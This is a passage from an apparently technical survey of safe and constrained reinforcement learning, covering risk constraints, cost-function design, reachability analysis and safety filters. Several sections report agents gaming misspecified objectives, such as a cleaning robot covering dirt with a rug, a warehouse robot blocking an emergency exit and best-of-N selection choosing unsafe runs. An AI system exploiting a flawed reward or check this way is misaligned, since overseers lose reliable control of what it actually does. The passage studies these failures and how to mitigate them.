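$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\nu}\left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C-\nu)\big]\right),$$

where $1-\alpha$ is the fraction of runs that counts as the worst. The best $\nu$ marks the cost at which this fraction begins. For policy B and the worst 5%, that cost is 0, because fewer than 5% of runs cost anything, and the formula gives $\frac{1}{0.05} \times 1 = 20$. For policy A the best $\nu$ is 1, and the result is 1.

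A constraint on CVaR limits the average cost of the worst runs, but a sufficiently rare disaster can still barely change that average. A run that costs 1,000 once in 10,000 runs adds only 2 to the mean of the worst 5%. Estimating CVaR also takes a lot of data, since a batch of 100 runs contains only five from the worst 5%. When Sootla and colleagues trained policies with a CVaR constraint, the method failed on a robot-arm task. It did better with two Safety Gym robots, although a significant number of runs still went over the budget.

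The strictest way to limit the total is an almost-sure constraint, $\Pr(C \le d) = 1$, under which every run must stay within the budget. An ordinary policy is badly equipped for this because it chooses actions without knowing how much of the budget it has already used. Sootla and colleagues therefore add the remaining budget to the state. Without discounting, it starts at $z_0 = d$ and changes by

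$$z_{t+1} = z_t - c(s_t, a_t).$$

A warehouse robot with a budget of 5 that has already made three close steps would have $z = 2$ and could start to keep its distance. If $z$ falls below zero, a large penalty $n$ replaces the normal task reward at every later step. The method changes only the environment, so it works with any standard algorithm.

In theory, as $n$ grows without limit, the optimal policy satisfies the constraint in every run, provided that some policy can. Training has to use a finite $n$. Raising it from 0 to 100 reduced the number of runs over the budget, but at 10,000 and above some runs exceeded the budget again, which Sootla and colleagues attribute to numerical problems. On a pendulum swing-up task, every test run with the method stayed within the budget, while CPO and the Lagrangian methods all had runs that exceeded it. In Safety Gym, a few of the method's runs still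 exceeded the budget. The method does not prevent violations during training, and a larger state usually requires more training data.

The remaining budget also lets a policy work under budgets it was not trained for. Policies trained with a budget of 60 worked about as well at 40 and 80 as policies trained for those budgets, and training on random budgets between 5 and 100 gave even fewer violations. A company that cannot choose a budget in advance could train one policy this way and compare its behaviour under several budgets.

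The two routes show how much reward each formulation gives up:

| Constraint | Largest share of runs on the fast route | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost at most 0.5 | 50% | 7 |
| At most 10% of runs cost more than 0.5 | 10% | 4.6 |
| Mean cost of the worst 5% of runs at most 0.5 | 2.5% | 4.15 |
| Every run costs at most 0.5 | 0% | 4 |

The designer still has to choose the 10% and the 5%, just like the budget. Wachi and colleagues also find that almost-sure constraints usually bring more safety and less reward than constraints on expected values, and they say the choice between the two depends on the application.

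### Constraints on every step

Some requirements do not concern totals at all. Zhao, He and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot holding a glass, which it may release only when the glass rests on a stable surface. Having put down a thousand glasses safely does not entitle the robot to drop the next one. A state-wise constraint expresses this by requiring

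$$c(s_t, a_t) \le w$$

at every step of every run, where $w$ is the highest cost that a single step may have.

Zhao and colleagues distinguish methods that allow violations during training and aim for safety only afterwards from methods that also keep every intermediate policy safe. Many methods in the first group learn to predict future cost and correct actions that look dangerous, so prediction errors weaken the guarantee. Methods in the second group require more prior knowledge. The designer must supply the equations of motion, an accurate simulator, a bound on how abruptly the system can change, or a starting policy that is already safe. These methods also tend to be more cautious, because they can explore only where they can rule out a violation.

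An almost-sure limit on the total is closely related to a state-wise constraint. Wachi and colleagues show that a run stays within its total budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget. The threshold $w$ is then the remaining budget, which can change from step to step. If the robot has used 3 of its 5 close steps, the next step may cost at most 2.

A designer can also obtain a state-wise constraint from an ordinary CMDP by setting the budget to zero. If the cost is never negative, the expected total can be zero only if every step costs zero in every run, leaving aside runs with probability zero. Discounting doesn't change this, because $\gamma^t$ is positive at every step for any positive $\gamma$. At a budget of zero, limits on the expected total cost, on the total cost of each run and on the cost of each step are therefore equivalent.

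This argument fails if the cost can be negative. The torque cost for the two-legged robot Bolt, for instance, is negative whenever the motor is below its torque limit. Summing this cost would let a step 0.2 newton-metres under the limit cancel a step 0.2 newton-metres over it. Replacing negative values with zero prevents this.

A zero budget can also be impossible to meet, and it works poorly with Lagrangian training. PPO-Lagrangian raises its weight after every batch with a violation and lowers it only when the average cost is below the budget, which cannot happen if the budget is zero and the cost is never negative. The guarantee of Calvo-Fullana and colleagues does not apply either, because it requires a policy whose cost is below the budget. In practice, trained policies often still commit some violations.

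### Can a better score replace the constraint?

A fixed penalty fails on the two routes, but a penalty is a very simple kind of score. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 17 ways of stating an objective, each of which ranks the policies in an environment. One way is at least as expressive as another if it can produce every ranking the other can, in every finite environment. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs, considering only policies that depend on the current state alone.

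One of the 17 formalisms gives each complete run a score and ranks policies by their expected score. The score can be any function of the run, so this formalism covers ordinary rewards, formulas in temporal logic, and reward machines, whose rewards depend on certain features of the history. Another, called outer multi-objective reinforcement learning, computes several expected returns and then applies any function to them.

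CMDPs are not among the 17, but their place follows from the definitions. If reward and cost share a discount factor, the function

$$f(J, J_C) = \begin{cases} J & \text{if } J_C \le d,\\ -M & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

with $-M$ below every possible reward return, puts all over-budget policies at the bottom and ranks the rest by reward. Outer multi-objective reinforcement learning can therefore express a constrained problem.

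In general, no score for complete runs can reproduce the constrained problem's ranking. If a run on the fast route scores $x$ and a run on the slow route scores $y$, the expected score of the coin flip is $(x+y)/2$, which cannot be higher than both $x$ and $y$. But the constrained problem ranks the coin flip above both routes. Subramani and colleagues use nearly the same argument to prove that no such score can express the aim of producing an outcome with at least 50% probability, with no credit for a higher probability.

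It is debatable whether this extra expressive power is worth having. By the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem in decision theory, anyone whose choices between lotteries satisfy certain axioms of rationality ranks them by an expected score. The constrained problem violates one of these axioms, independence, which requires that if one option is better than another, it stays better when both are mixed in the same proportion with the same third option. With a budget of 0.5, the slow route is better than the fast route, which is over budget. Mixing the fast route half and half with the slow route gives the coin flip, while mixing the slow route with itself gives the slow route. The slow route should therefore be better than the coin flip, but the coin flip ranks higher in the constrained problem. Subramani and colleagues acknowledge this tension and ask whether there is much to gain from going beyond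 scores for complete runs.

The best defence of the constraint is that a budget often covers many runs together. If a regulator limits the number of accidents a fleet may have in a year, the outcome that matters is the whole year's record. Scoring whole years breaks no axiom, and the coin flip is then just a way of dividing the permitted total among runs. This defence does not help if each run puts a different person at risk and each person has a claim to the same protection.

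Limits on expected cost also cannot allow two policies while ruling out a coin flip between them, because the coin flip's expected costs are averages of theirs. Suppose warehouse staff can work with a robot that always passes on the left or one that always passes on the right, but not with one that picks a side at random. No set of such limits can accept the first two robots and reject the third. More expressive formalisms can make such distinctions, but Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable to optimise in general.

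### When a penalty is enough

Nangue Tasse and colleagues take the opposite view to the advocates of constraints. Since a cost function is itself hard to design, they prefer to keep a single reward and find the right penalty for unsafe states. Their result concerns tasks in which the agent must eventually reach an end state, some end states are unsafe, and there is no discounting. They call a policy safe if it makes the probability of ending in an unsafe state as low as possible. A sufficient penalty is then any reward for unsafe states below

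$$\bar{R}_{\min} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\; (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\,\frac{D}{C}\right\}.$$

Here $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest task rewards, and the argument requires their range to include 0. $D$ is the largest expected number of steps a policy can take to reach an end state. $C$ measures how much control the agent has over its safety, and is not a cost in this formula. It is the smallest nonzero difference that a change of policy can make to the probability of ending safely. If rewards run from −1 to 0, $D$ is 20 and $C$ is 0.5, the penalty must be below −40. The less the agent's actions affect its safety, the larger the penalty has to be.

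The further claim in the paper's theorem, that any milder penalty leaves the optimal policy unsafe, is too strong. For a single choice between a safe end state worth 1 and an unsafe one, with task rewards from 0 to 1, the formula gives a penalty of −1, yet −0.5 already makes the safe choice optimal. The formula is better read as giving a penalty large enough for every task of a given size, which is still useful because the designer does not have to guess.

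Computing $D$ and $C$ exactly is impractical in large environments, so the agent estimates the penalty from the range of its value estimates as it learns. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tested this on a Safety Gym navigation task, modified so that any collision with a hazard ends the run. Agents trained with CPO or a Lagrangian method, both with a budget of zero, still collided fairly often. Agents trained with the learned penalty failed far less often but also earned a lower return. The theorem does not cover the original benchmark, where the robot can drive on after touching a hazard.

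The result applies to a different problem from the two-route example, so the two are consistent. If harm on the fast route ended the run, a large enough penalty would make the agent take the slow route, for a reward of 4, whatever the budget. That is right for a robot whose designer wants the lowest possible risk of hitting someone, however much speed is lost. In the warehouse, though, a close step does not end the shift and the company has agreed to tolerate five of them, so the method does not fit. It also treats all unsafe states as equally bad so far, so harming a baby counts the same as breaking a vase. Nangue Tasse and colleagues suggest scaling the penalty by severity as future work, but someone would have to choose the scale.

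## What goes wrong in training with a hand-written cost

After deciding what to constrain and how, a designer still has to write the cost function. If the function omits a harm, training can push the policy towards that harm. Even a function that omits nothing may give the learner too little information to avoid the harms it covers.

### How an incomplete cost moves harm elsewhere

Suppose the warehouse robot's cost function counts steps too close to a person but not time spent blocking an emergency exit. As before, the short aisle gives 60 deliveries and 40 close steps a shift, and the best policy within the budget of 5 close steps makes 42.5 deliveries. But now the short aisle has a recess in front of an emergency exit. If the robot pulls into the recess whenever a packer approaches, it makes 55 deliveries with only 4 close steps, but it blocks the exit for an hour and a half each shift.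 The best policy within the budget does this on 35 of every 36 shifts. On the remaining shift it ignores the packers, which uses up the rest of the budget.

A robot trained on deliveries alone would never stop in the recess, because stopping there loses it five deliveries. The company's robot blocks the exit because of the constraint on closeness. The company could add a second cost for blocking exits, with a budget of zero, but the robot might then stop in front of the fire extinguishers, where it would do almost as well.

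*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) describes a milder form of the problem, in which a robot has to move a box and its objective doesn't mention a vase in the way. The robot has no reason to protect the vase, and it has a reason to break it only if the vase blocks the best route. The warehouse robot's case is worse because that robot gains from blocking the exit.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, show when such omissions do damage. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and physical limits force trade-offs among them. A robot optimises an objective that mentions only some of them. If the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the robot could lower it, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the state would not be final.

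One example is a system that recommends content. Its total value is the sum of ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, but the designers include only the first two in the objective. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100, and none can fall below zero. Suppose the system starts at 1, 1, 7 and 7, a total of 16. Shifting effort towards the first two raises the total to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5, so a designer who checked only the early results would see steady improvement. But the system keeps shifting effort until it reaches about 7.1, 7.1, 0 and 0, a total of 14.1.

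A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. It assumes that, for every level of total value, the feasible states at or above that level form a bounded set. Both theorems concern a single objective without a budget, but the exchange argument also applies when there is one. If blocking the exit longer allows more deliveries within the budget, a policy that leaves the exit clear is not optimal. A harm that gains the robot nothing, such as scratching its own paint, need not increase.

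A proxy can also cover every outcome and still give one of them the wrong value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a railway junction where two switches allow four outcomes. The agent's values match people's on three of them, the best of which scores 0.9, but it gives the fourth, a train crash, a score of 1, so optimising its values leads to the crash. The paper proves that if people regard no state as perfect, there is always a proxy like this with only one wrong value. The proof doesn't show that such an error is likely, since it has to fall on the worst state and make it look the best. With a cost function, though, a harm that nobody counted may well lie on a shortcut, where the reward is high.

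### Side effects and exploits in experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests for harms that the objective omits. An agent moves around a grid that follows Conway's Game of Life, where each cell lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain patterns. Other patterns, coloured green, are fragile, but damaging them does not change the reward.

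Early in training with PPO, damage to the green patterns fell by 30 to 50% as the agents learned to focus on their task. After that, the agents became more efficient but no safer. For instance, walking through a fragile green pattern was easier than crossing a chaotic yellow one that would have grown back.

Wainwright and Eckersley argue that real side effects are too numerous to list, so instead of a penalty specific to green cells, they tried a general penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. When the penalty was large, agents tended to do nothing and never finished their tasks. In levels where some cells kept producing new patterns, the penalty rewarded agents for destroying those patterns, because this brought the grid closer to its starting state.

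A cost can work if the designer knows every exploit. In Osei (2026), *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, a robot cleans a 5-by-5 grid with four pieces of dirt. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt with a rug scores as well as removing it. A robot trained on the sensor covered two pieces of dirt and took none to the bin. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece covered and a cost of 1 if the robot was still carrying dirt when the run ended. Over any run, this gives

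$$\text{rise in the sensor's count} = \text{pieces delivered} + \text{total cost},$$

because the robot must have delivered, covered or kept every piece that the sensor no longer registers.

With the cost, the robot covered nothing and delivered two pieces. It was still holding a third at the end, so the cost had not fallen to zero. Training also relied on 20 demonstrations of genuine cleaning, which made up half of every batch. In an earlier version, newer data overwrote the demonstrations and the robot drifted back towards its old behaviour. The equation holds because this small world has only two ways to fool the sensor, and Osei had assigned a cost to both.

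*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes exploits of a flawed score from exploits of a missing constraint in the environment, but notes that the boundary is unclear. The cleaning robot could fit either category, since the designer could fix the sensor or forbid the robot to use the rug. But *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that an agent can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a misspecified reward.

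Sometimes the cost covers the right harm but misses some instances of it, as with the detector that overlooks crouching people. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, show that a low error rate gives little protection if the system searches hard for reward. They analyse a system that generates $N$ outputs (which can be complete runs of a fixed policy), discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the remaining one with the highest predicted reward.

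Suppose 1% of the warehouse robot's runs are unsafe but pass the check, and these runs score higher than any safe run because squeezing past crouching packers saves time. The best of 100 runs is then unsafe with probability $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$, and the best of 500 with probability 0.99. Favouring high-scoring runs less strongly makes choosing an unsafe run less likely, but the unsafe runs still pass the check. The analysis covers selection among finished runs, not the gradual updates of PPO-Lagrangian. However, training also searches for high reward among policies that appear safe.

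### When a correct cost gives too little guidance

With an indicator cost, a robot two centimetres from a hazard gets the same cost as one on the far side of the room. The cost critic can learn to predict violations only from those the robot has already committed.

He, Zhao and Liu (2023), in *AutoCost*, trained CPO and PPO-Lagrangian in Safety Gym with a cost budget of zero, which allows no violations and is in effect a state-wise constraint. Neither method reached zero violations, even after training had converged, although with a budget of 0.5 the average cost fell to about 0.5. They call their cost an indicator, but the paper's appendix defines the cost of a hazard as how deep the robot has gone into it. Under either definition, the cost is zero everywhere outside the hazard, so it gives no warning before the robot enters.

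He et al. first tried stricter budgets. When every cost is 0 or more, no policy can meet a negative budget, so the algorithm is always in violation. CPO then updates its policy only to reduce cost. It came close to zero violations with a budget of −0.1 and reached zero with −1, but lost much of its reward. PPO-Lagrangian did no better with a negative budget than with a budget of zero. The budget affects its policy only through the weight on cost, which already cannot fall when the budget is zero.

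They then tried a dense cost, one that gives a signal on many steps and not just at violations. Let $\ell_t$ be the distance to the nearest hazard at step $t$. The cost was

$$c(s_t) = \max(\ell_{t-1} - \ell_t,\; 0),$$

so the robot paid for every movement towards a hazard. CPO quickly reached zero violations but earned much less reward. PPO-Lagrangian came close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. The same cost can therefore suit one algorithm and hamper another. It is also very conservative, since moving from ten metres away to nine costs as much as moving from two to one.

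Small changes to the formula had large effects. Without the maximum, the cost can be negative, as with Bolt's torque cost, so a robot could drive through a hazard and cancel the cost by ending the run far away. Neither algorithm reached zero violations with this version. Another version assigned a cost of 1 to any step that did not increase the distance. It nearly or entirely eliminated violations, but the reward collapsed under both algorithms.

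### Searching for a cost that trains well

After these failures, He and colleagues automated the design of the cost. They kept the benchmark's own cost and added a second, learned one, computed by a small neural network. The network takes eight distance readings, passes them through four hidden units and returns a non-negative cost. AutoCost searches for good values for the network's 41 parameters.

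1. Create 50 candidate networks with random parameters.
2. For each candidate, train one policy with CPO and another with PPO-Lagrangian until they converge, using the sum of the original and learned costs.
3. Rank the candidates by how much of the original cost their two policies still incur, and keep the best 10%. If more than 10% have no violations, rank those by reward.
4. Produce the next set of candidates by adding random noise to the survivors' parameters or rescaling them, and return to step 2.

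None of the first 50 candidates eliminated violations, but later generations contained more and more that did. The search used a single task, in which a simple robot drives to a goal among hazards. It took 54.1 hours on a machine with two graphics cards. With the best candidate, both algorithms also reached zero violations on tasks with fixed pillars or a box to push, and with the wheeled Car robot. On the four-legged Doggo, PPO-Lagrangian learned useful behaviour without violations, but CPO received hardly any reward with or without the learned cost. The learned cost generally reduced reward, though less than the cruder fixes had.

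A map of the learned cost shows a margin around each hazard where the robot is penalized before it enters the hazard itself. A hand-made margin three times the normal size also eliminated violations but earned less reward. He and colleagues concede that their cost is specific to Safety Gym and the two algorithms used in the search, and suggest repeating the search for other settings.

The sum of the original and learned costs stayed above the budget of zero even after violations of the original cost had stopped. The learned cost therefore worked by continuing to penalize the policy. Anyone who judged the trained robot by this sum would have called a policy with no violations unsafe.

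### Grading the danger near an obstacle

Another way to give earlier warning is to check what the policy would do in similar situations. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* (Marchesini, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) starts from simple rules, such as "if there is an obstacle close in front, do not go forward". Each rule defines a region of sensor readings and an action to avoid there. When the robot enters that region, the method samples other readings from the region and runs each through the policy network. If the network outputs the forbidden action for 30 of 100 samples, the violation is 0.3, and the method subtracts this from the reward. The robot learns about many dangerous situations without colliding in each.

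The violation metric depends on the current policy as well as the state and action, so it changes as the policy learns and isn't a cost function $c(s,a)$. Exact verification took an average of 2 minutes 37 seconds, too slow for use during training. Sampling 100 points took about 0.05 seconds and gave nearly the same value.

Marchesini and colleagues compared the methods on a wheeled robot in a simulated test area that was not used in training. The robot could drive through the obstacles, but each collision incurred a cost.

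| Training method | Goals reached | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no penalty | 10.0 | 52.0 |
| PPO, penalty for collisions | 6.4 | 25.5 |
| PPO, violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.5 | 18.2 |

The agent trained with the violation penalty reached three times as many goals as PPO-Lagrangian at about the same cost. Part of this advantage may come from the designer's knowledge, since the hand-written rules gave the agent extra information. Even so, its cost was still far from zero.

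The hand-written rules were also incomplete. On average, fewer than one applied to each unsafe state the robot encountered. After a collision, the method therefore adds a rule against taking the same action in a small region around that state. This extends the rules to new kinds of collision, but the method still needs a way to recognise that a collision has happened.

*Safety Modulation* (Zhang and Guo, 2025) keeps the environment's cost but changes how it affects the reward. It multiplies the reward by a weight that depends on the cost so far plus the predicted future cost. In the paper's example, with a budget of 25, the weight stays near 1 until this total approaches 25, is 0 at 25, and is about −2 at 26. A negative weight would turn a negative reward into a bonus, so the penalty works as intended only when rewards are positive.

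### Costs written by language models

Language models can write cost functions as program code, which saves the designer from choosing a formula. *E2CFD* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives a language model the original reward and cost code, along with descriptions of the task and the safety requirement. The model proposes several cost functions, and the designers add imperfect ones of their own. A program removes code with syntax errors, and people reject functions that contradict the requirement. The system then trains policies with the remaining functions, scores the functions, and combines them in proportion to their scores. The language model starts the next round from the combined function.

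In a test of E2CFD on one Safety Gym task with fixed hazards, plain PPO entered hazards 0.22 times per run. With E2CFD, the rate fell to zero and the robot still completed every run, although training took 1.6 times as long. Scoring policies early in training reduced the extra time to 8% but left 0.023 entries per run.

The language model also wrote the fitness score that ranks the policies. A second fitness score from the same model, also applied late in training, selected a cost function whose policy completed only 87% of runs and still averaged 0.013 hazard entries per run. The choice of score therefore affects which behaviour the method selects. For an ordinary budget, Wang and colleagues' ideal score ranks policies in the same order as the constrained problem, so it already contains the cost function that the method is supposed to improve.

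Cardenoso and Caarls (2025), in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*, found that selection matters just as much for rewards. Their system generates reward functions from task descriptions, without preset performance measures. The average reward function failed, and finding good ones took several runs.

The most extensive test of costs written by language models is PROCO (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*), a method for learning from recorded data that contain no violations. Such data can mislead because, if an operator stops a robot just before it hits an obstacle, every recorded state is safe, even though the robot's momentum would have carried it into the obstacle without the operator. PROCO uses a language model to write a cost function stricter than the stated constraint,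 so that it also flags states near real danger. A learned model of the environment then simulates what would have happened next to produce examples of violations.

Before using a cost function, the method checks it against 100 real examples of unsafe behaviour kept apart from the training data. The function must flag all 100, and the share of safe data it flags must fall within a set range. If the function fails either test, the language model gets the results and tries again.

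The researchers classed a policy as safe if its average cost was at most 10 per run. FISOR, an existing method for learning from recordings, produced safe policies on none of the 17 Safety-Gymnasium tasks by itself and on 15 with PROCO. Adding PROCO to two other methods raised the number of tasks with safe policies from one to 12 and from two to eight.

The gain in safety came with a large loss of reward. For FISOR, average reward fell from 0.50 to 0.14 on a scale where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest returns in the recorded data. It was below 0.1 on nine of the 17 tasks, so some of the safety may come from robots that accomplish very little.

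When PROCO was tested without its check against real data, safety was poor. Safety was also poor when the researchers did not ask for a cost stricter than the described constraint. Among the language models tested, OpenAI's o4-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave similar results, while results with DeepSeek R1 were less safe.

### What automated design still needs from the designer

AutoCost ranks candidate costs by violations of the original cost, E2CFD needs a fitness score, and PROCO needs examples that someone has correctly labelled unsafe. If the warehouse company ran AutoCost with a count of close steps, the search might find a cost that keeps the robot away from people with fewer lost deliveries. A robot trained with that cost could still wait in front of the emergency exit, because blocking the exit would not lower a candidate's rank.

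These methods can still make the designer's task easier. Training needs a cost at every step, but AutoCost selects its candidates using only the total violations of each finished policy. People who cannot write a formula for danger could therefore inspect the finished policies and count the violations, including blocked exits. This would take a lot of work, because each generation has 50 candidates with two policies each. Watching ten shifts of every policy would mean reviewing 1,000 shifts before the first selection.

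## Specifying states to avoid: failure sets, safety filters and reversibility

AutoCost and similar methods search for a number to assign to every step. A designer may find it easier to say which states count as failure, such as a robot touching a person or a vehicle lying on its roof. Researchers in one branch of control theory start from such a set of states and determine whether the system can still avoid failure from its current state, rather than how much harm a policy accumulates.

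### Failure sets and backward reachable tubes

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stopped lorry and has no room to swerve. The failure set contains the states in which the car has hit the lorry. An indicator cost stays at 0 until the collision, although the collision may have become unavoidable well before then. A car at speed $v$ that brakes at a constant rate $a$ needs $v^2/2a$ to stop. This car can brake at 8 m/s² on a dry road and needs 25 m to stop, but on a wet road it can brake at only 5 m/s² and needs 40 m. At 30 m from the lorry, it can still stop if the road is dry, but if the road is wet it will hit the lorry at 10 m/s even with the brakes fully on.

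The states from which failure is inevitable form the backward reachable tube. In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) stress that the tube depends on the system's dynamics, while the failure set does not. The lorry is in the same place on both roads, but at 20 m/s the tube begins 40 m before it on the wet road and 25 m before it on the other. At 10 m/s on the wet road, the tube covers only the last 10 m. (Safe demonstrations also reveal the tube rather than the failure set, as the paper's title suggests.) A designer who names the failure set doesn't have to choose a safe distance for every speed and road surface, because the distance follows from the dynamics, but someone has to know those dynamics.

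Qadri and colleagues' definition also allows for disturbances such as wind or changes in friction. A state is safe only if the robot can avoid failure whatever the disturbance does. Treating people as disturbances therefore leads to extreme caution. If packers walk faster than the warehouse robot drives, a packer who chased it could always catch it, so every state on an open floor belongs to the tube. The survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024) lists this conservatism among the field's open problems and suggests modelling disturbances with probabilities.

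Like a state-wise constraint, a tube has no budget for violations. This suits collisions but is too strict for the close steps that the warehouse company tolerates.

### The safety value function

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a method for computing the tube. The designer describes the failure set with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative inside the set and positive outside it. For the car, $\ell$ can be the distance to the lorry, with negative numbers for positions beyond the point of impact. The safety value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from now on if it acts as safely as it can. It satisfies

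$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\},$$

where $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows action $a$. The worst margin from here on is either the present one or the worst one after the best available action. At 30 m and 20 m/s, the car's value is $30 - 25 = 5$ on the dry road and $30 - 40 = -10$ on the wet one. The tube consists of the states with a negative value, and the safest action in any state is the one that leads to the highest next value. Nothing in this equation adds up. Ten passes at a distance of one metre have the same value as a single pass.

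The traditional way to solve the equation is to divide the state space into a grid. According to the survey by Ganai and colleagues, this has worked in practice for systems with at most six dimensions. With 100 grid points per dimension, a six-dimensional grid has a trillion points, and a walking robot's state has many more than six dimensions.

Reinforcement learning can instead train a neural network to approximate $V$ from sampled steps, but the equation above makes a poor training target. If a car stays parked 10 m from the lorry, its next state is the same as its current one, so the equation becomes $V = \min(10, V)$. The correct value of 10 satisfies this, but so does −50, so an estimate that starts too low may never rise to 10.

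Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, brought a discounted version of the equation into reinforcement learning:

$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

For the parked car, only $V = 10$ satisfies it. More generally, each update shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates to at most $\gamma$ times its previous size, so repeated updates converge to a single solution. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. Fisac and colleagues used the update to learn safe sets and safe policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state dimensions. The 2024 survey lists a later method that worked with 112.

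The discount also moves the boundary of the tube, so that some states from which failure is unavoidable are classified as safe. Suppose a robot's margin stays at 10 until an unavoidable failure takes it to −1, where it remains. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted value $n$ steps before the failure is $10 - 11 \times 0.99^n$, which is wrongly positive at ten or more steps before the failure. With $\gamma = 0.999$, it is wrongly positive only at 96 or more steps. The error vanishes as $\gamma$ approaches 1, but learning becomes slower. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) derives a different discounted update whose only solution is the exact reachability value, and its numerical results agree closely with those of traditional solvers.

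### Barrier functions and safety filters

A control barrier function turns a margin into a condition on each action. Let $b(s)$ be positive in the region where the system should stay and negative outside it. An action is acceptable if

$$\dot{b}(s,a) + \nu\, b(s) \ge 0,$$

where $\dot{b}$ is the rate at which the action changes $b$, and $\nu$ is a positive constant. The margin may shrink quickly while it is large but only slowly once it is small. If it starts above zero and every action meets the condition, it never reaches zero.

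For the car on the dry road, $b$ can be the safety value, which is the distance to the lorry minus the stopping distance. With $\nu = 1$ per second, a car at 20 m/s may accelerate at most at $8\,(b/20 - 1)$ m/s².

| Distance to the lorry | $b$ | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 25 | 2 m/s² |
| 45 m | 20 | 0 |
| 30 m | 5 | −6 m/s² |
| 25 m | 0 | −8 m/s² |

The distance to the lorry alone would not work as $b$, because the condition would then allow the car to travel at 20 m/s when it is 20 m away, although it needs 25 m to stop. A moment later, no amount of braking would satisfy the condition. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that there is no systematic way to find a valid barrier function for general nonlinear systems, and that the region a barrier function certifies as safe can be smaller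 than necessary.

A safety filter uses $V$ or $b$ to check the actions that a policy proposes. Suppose the policy proposes holding speed when 30 m from the lorry on the dry road. A barrier filter replaces this with the nearest permitted action, which is braking at 6 m/s². *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* used this kind of filter to correct a real robot's commands. Designers can also build filters from rules in temporal logic.

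A filter based on $V$ often uses a simple switch, as in Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*:

$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V(s') > \epsilon,\\ a_{\text{safest}} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $s'$ is the state that the proposed action would lead to. With $\epsilon = 0$, this lets the car hold its speed until about 25 m and then brakes as hard as possible. In theory that is enough, but designers often choose a threshold above zero to allow for numerical error and delays. With $\epsilon = 5$ the car would start braking at about 30 m.

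The filter requires no information about the task, so the same one can supervise a new policy, a half-trained policy or a human operator. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues) uses this property to combine reachability analysis with any learning algorithm.

### Training a policy with reachability

A policy with a safety filter may keep heading for the edge of the tube and rely on the filter to stop it. Reachability can also be used to train the policy itself, as in an earlier method, reachability constrained reinforcement learning (RCRL). RCRL maximises reward in states from which the policy can avoid all violations, and minimises the worst future violation in other states.

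Ganai, Gong and colleagues see two problems with this method. It assumes that the environment and the policy are deterministic, and it ignores every violation except the worst. Under it, a robot that must go 30 cm into a hazard at some point gains nothing by avoiding ten incursions of 20 cm. So it makes sense to add up the harm when some of it is unavoidable.

Their own method, RESPO, does so. In an environment with chance, few states are perfectly safe, so a network estimates the probability $\phi(s)$ that even the safest policy will commit a violation. RESPO then maximises the average over starting states of

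$$\big(1-\phi(s)\big)\,V_r(s) - \phi(s)\,V_c(s),$$

where $V_r(s)$ and $V_c(s)$ are the expected discounted reward and cost from state $s$. Where the policy can avoid violations, a further constraint requires $V_c(s) = 0$. RESPO therefore pursues reward in safe states, subject to a budget of zero, and limits the damage in hopeless ones. For systems in which chance plays no part, Ganai, Gong and colleagues prove that with a discount factor close enough to 1, the optimal policy returns to safety whenever it can.

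RESPO was tested against seven other safe methods in six simulated environments, including two from Safety Gym. It usually earned the most reward among the safe methods while keeping violations low. On a running task with a simulated cheetah, it earned the most reward and had no violations. On a Safety Gym task in which a robot presses buttons among moving obstacles, RCRL earned slightly more reward than RESPO but had over three times as many violations. PPO-Lagrangian with a budget of zero had few violations but earned almost no reward. The comparison with CMDP methods that had a positive budget is less informative, because the budget permitted them some cost.

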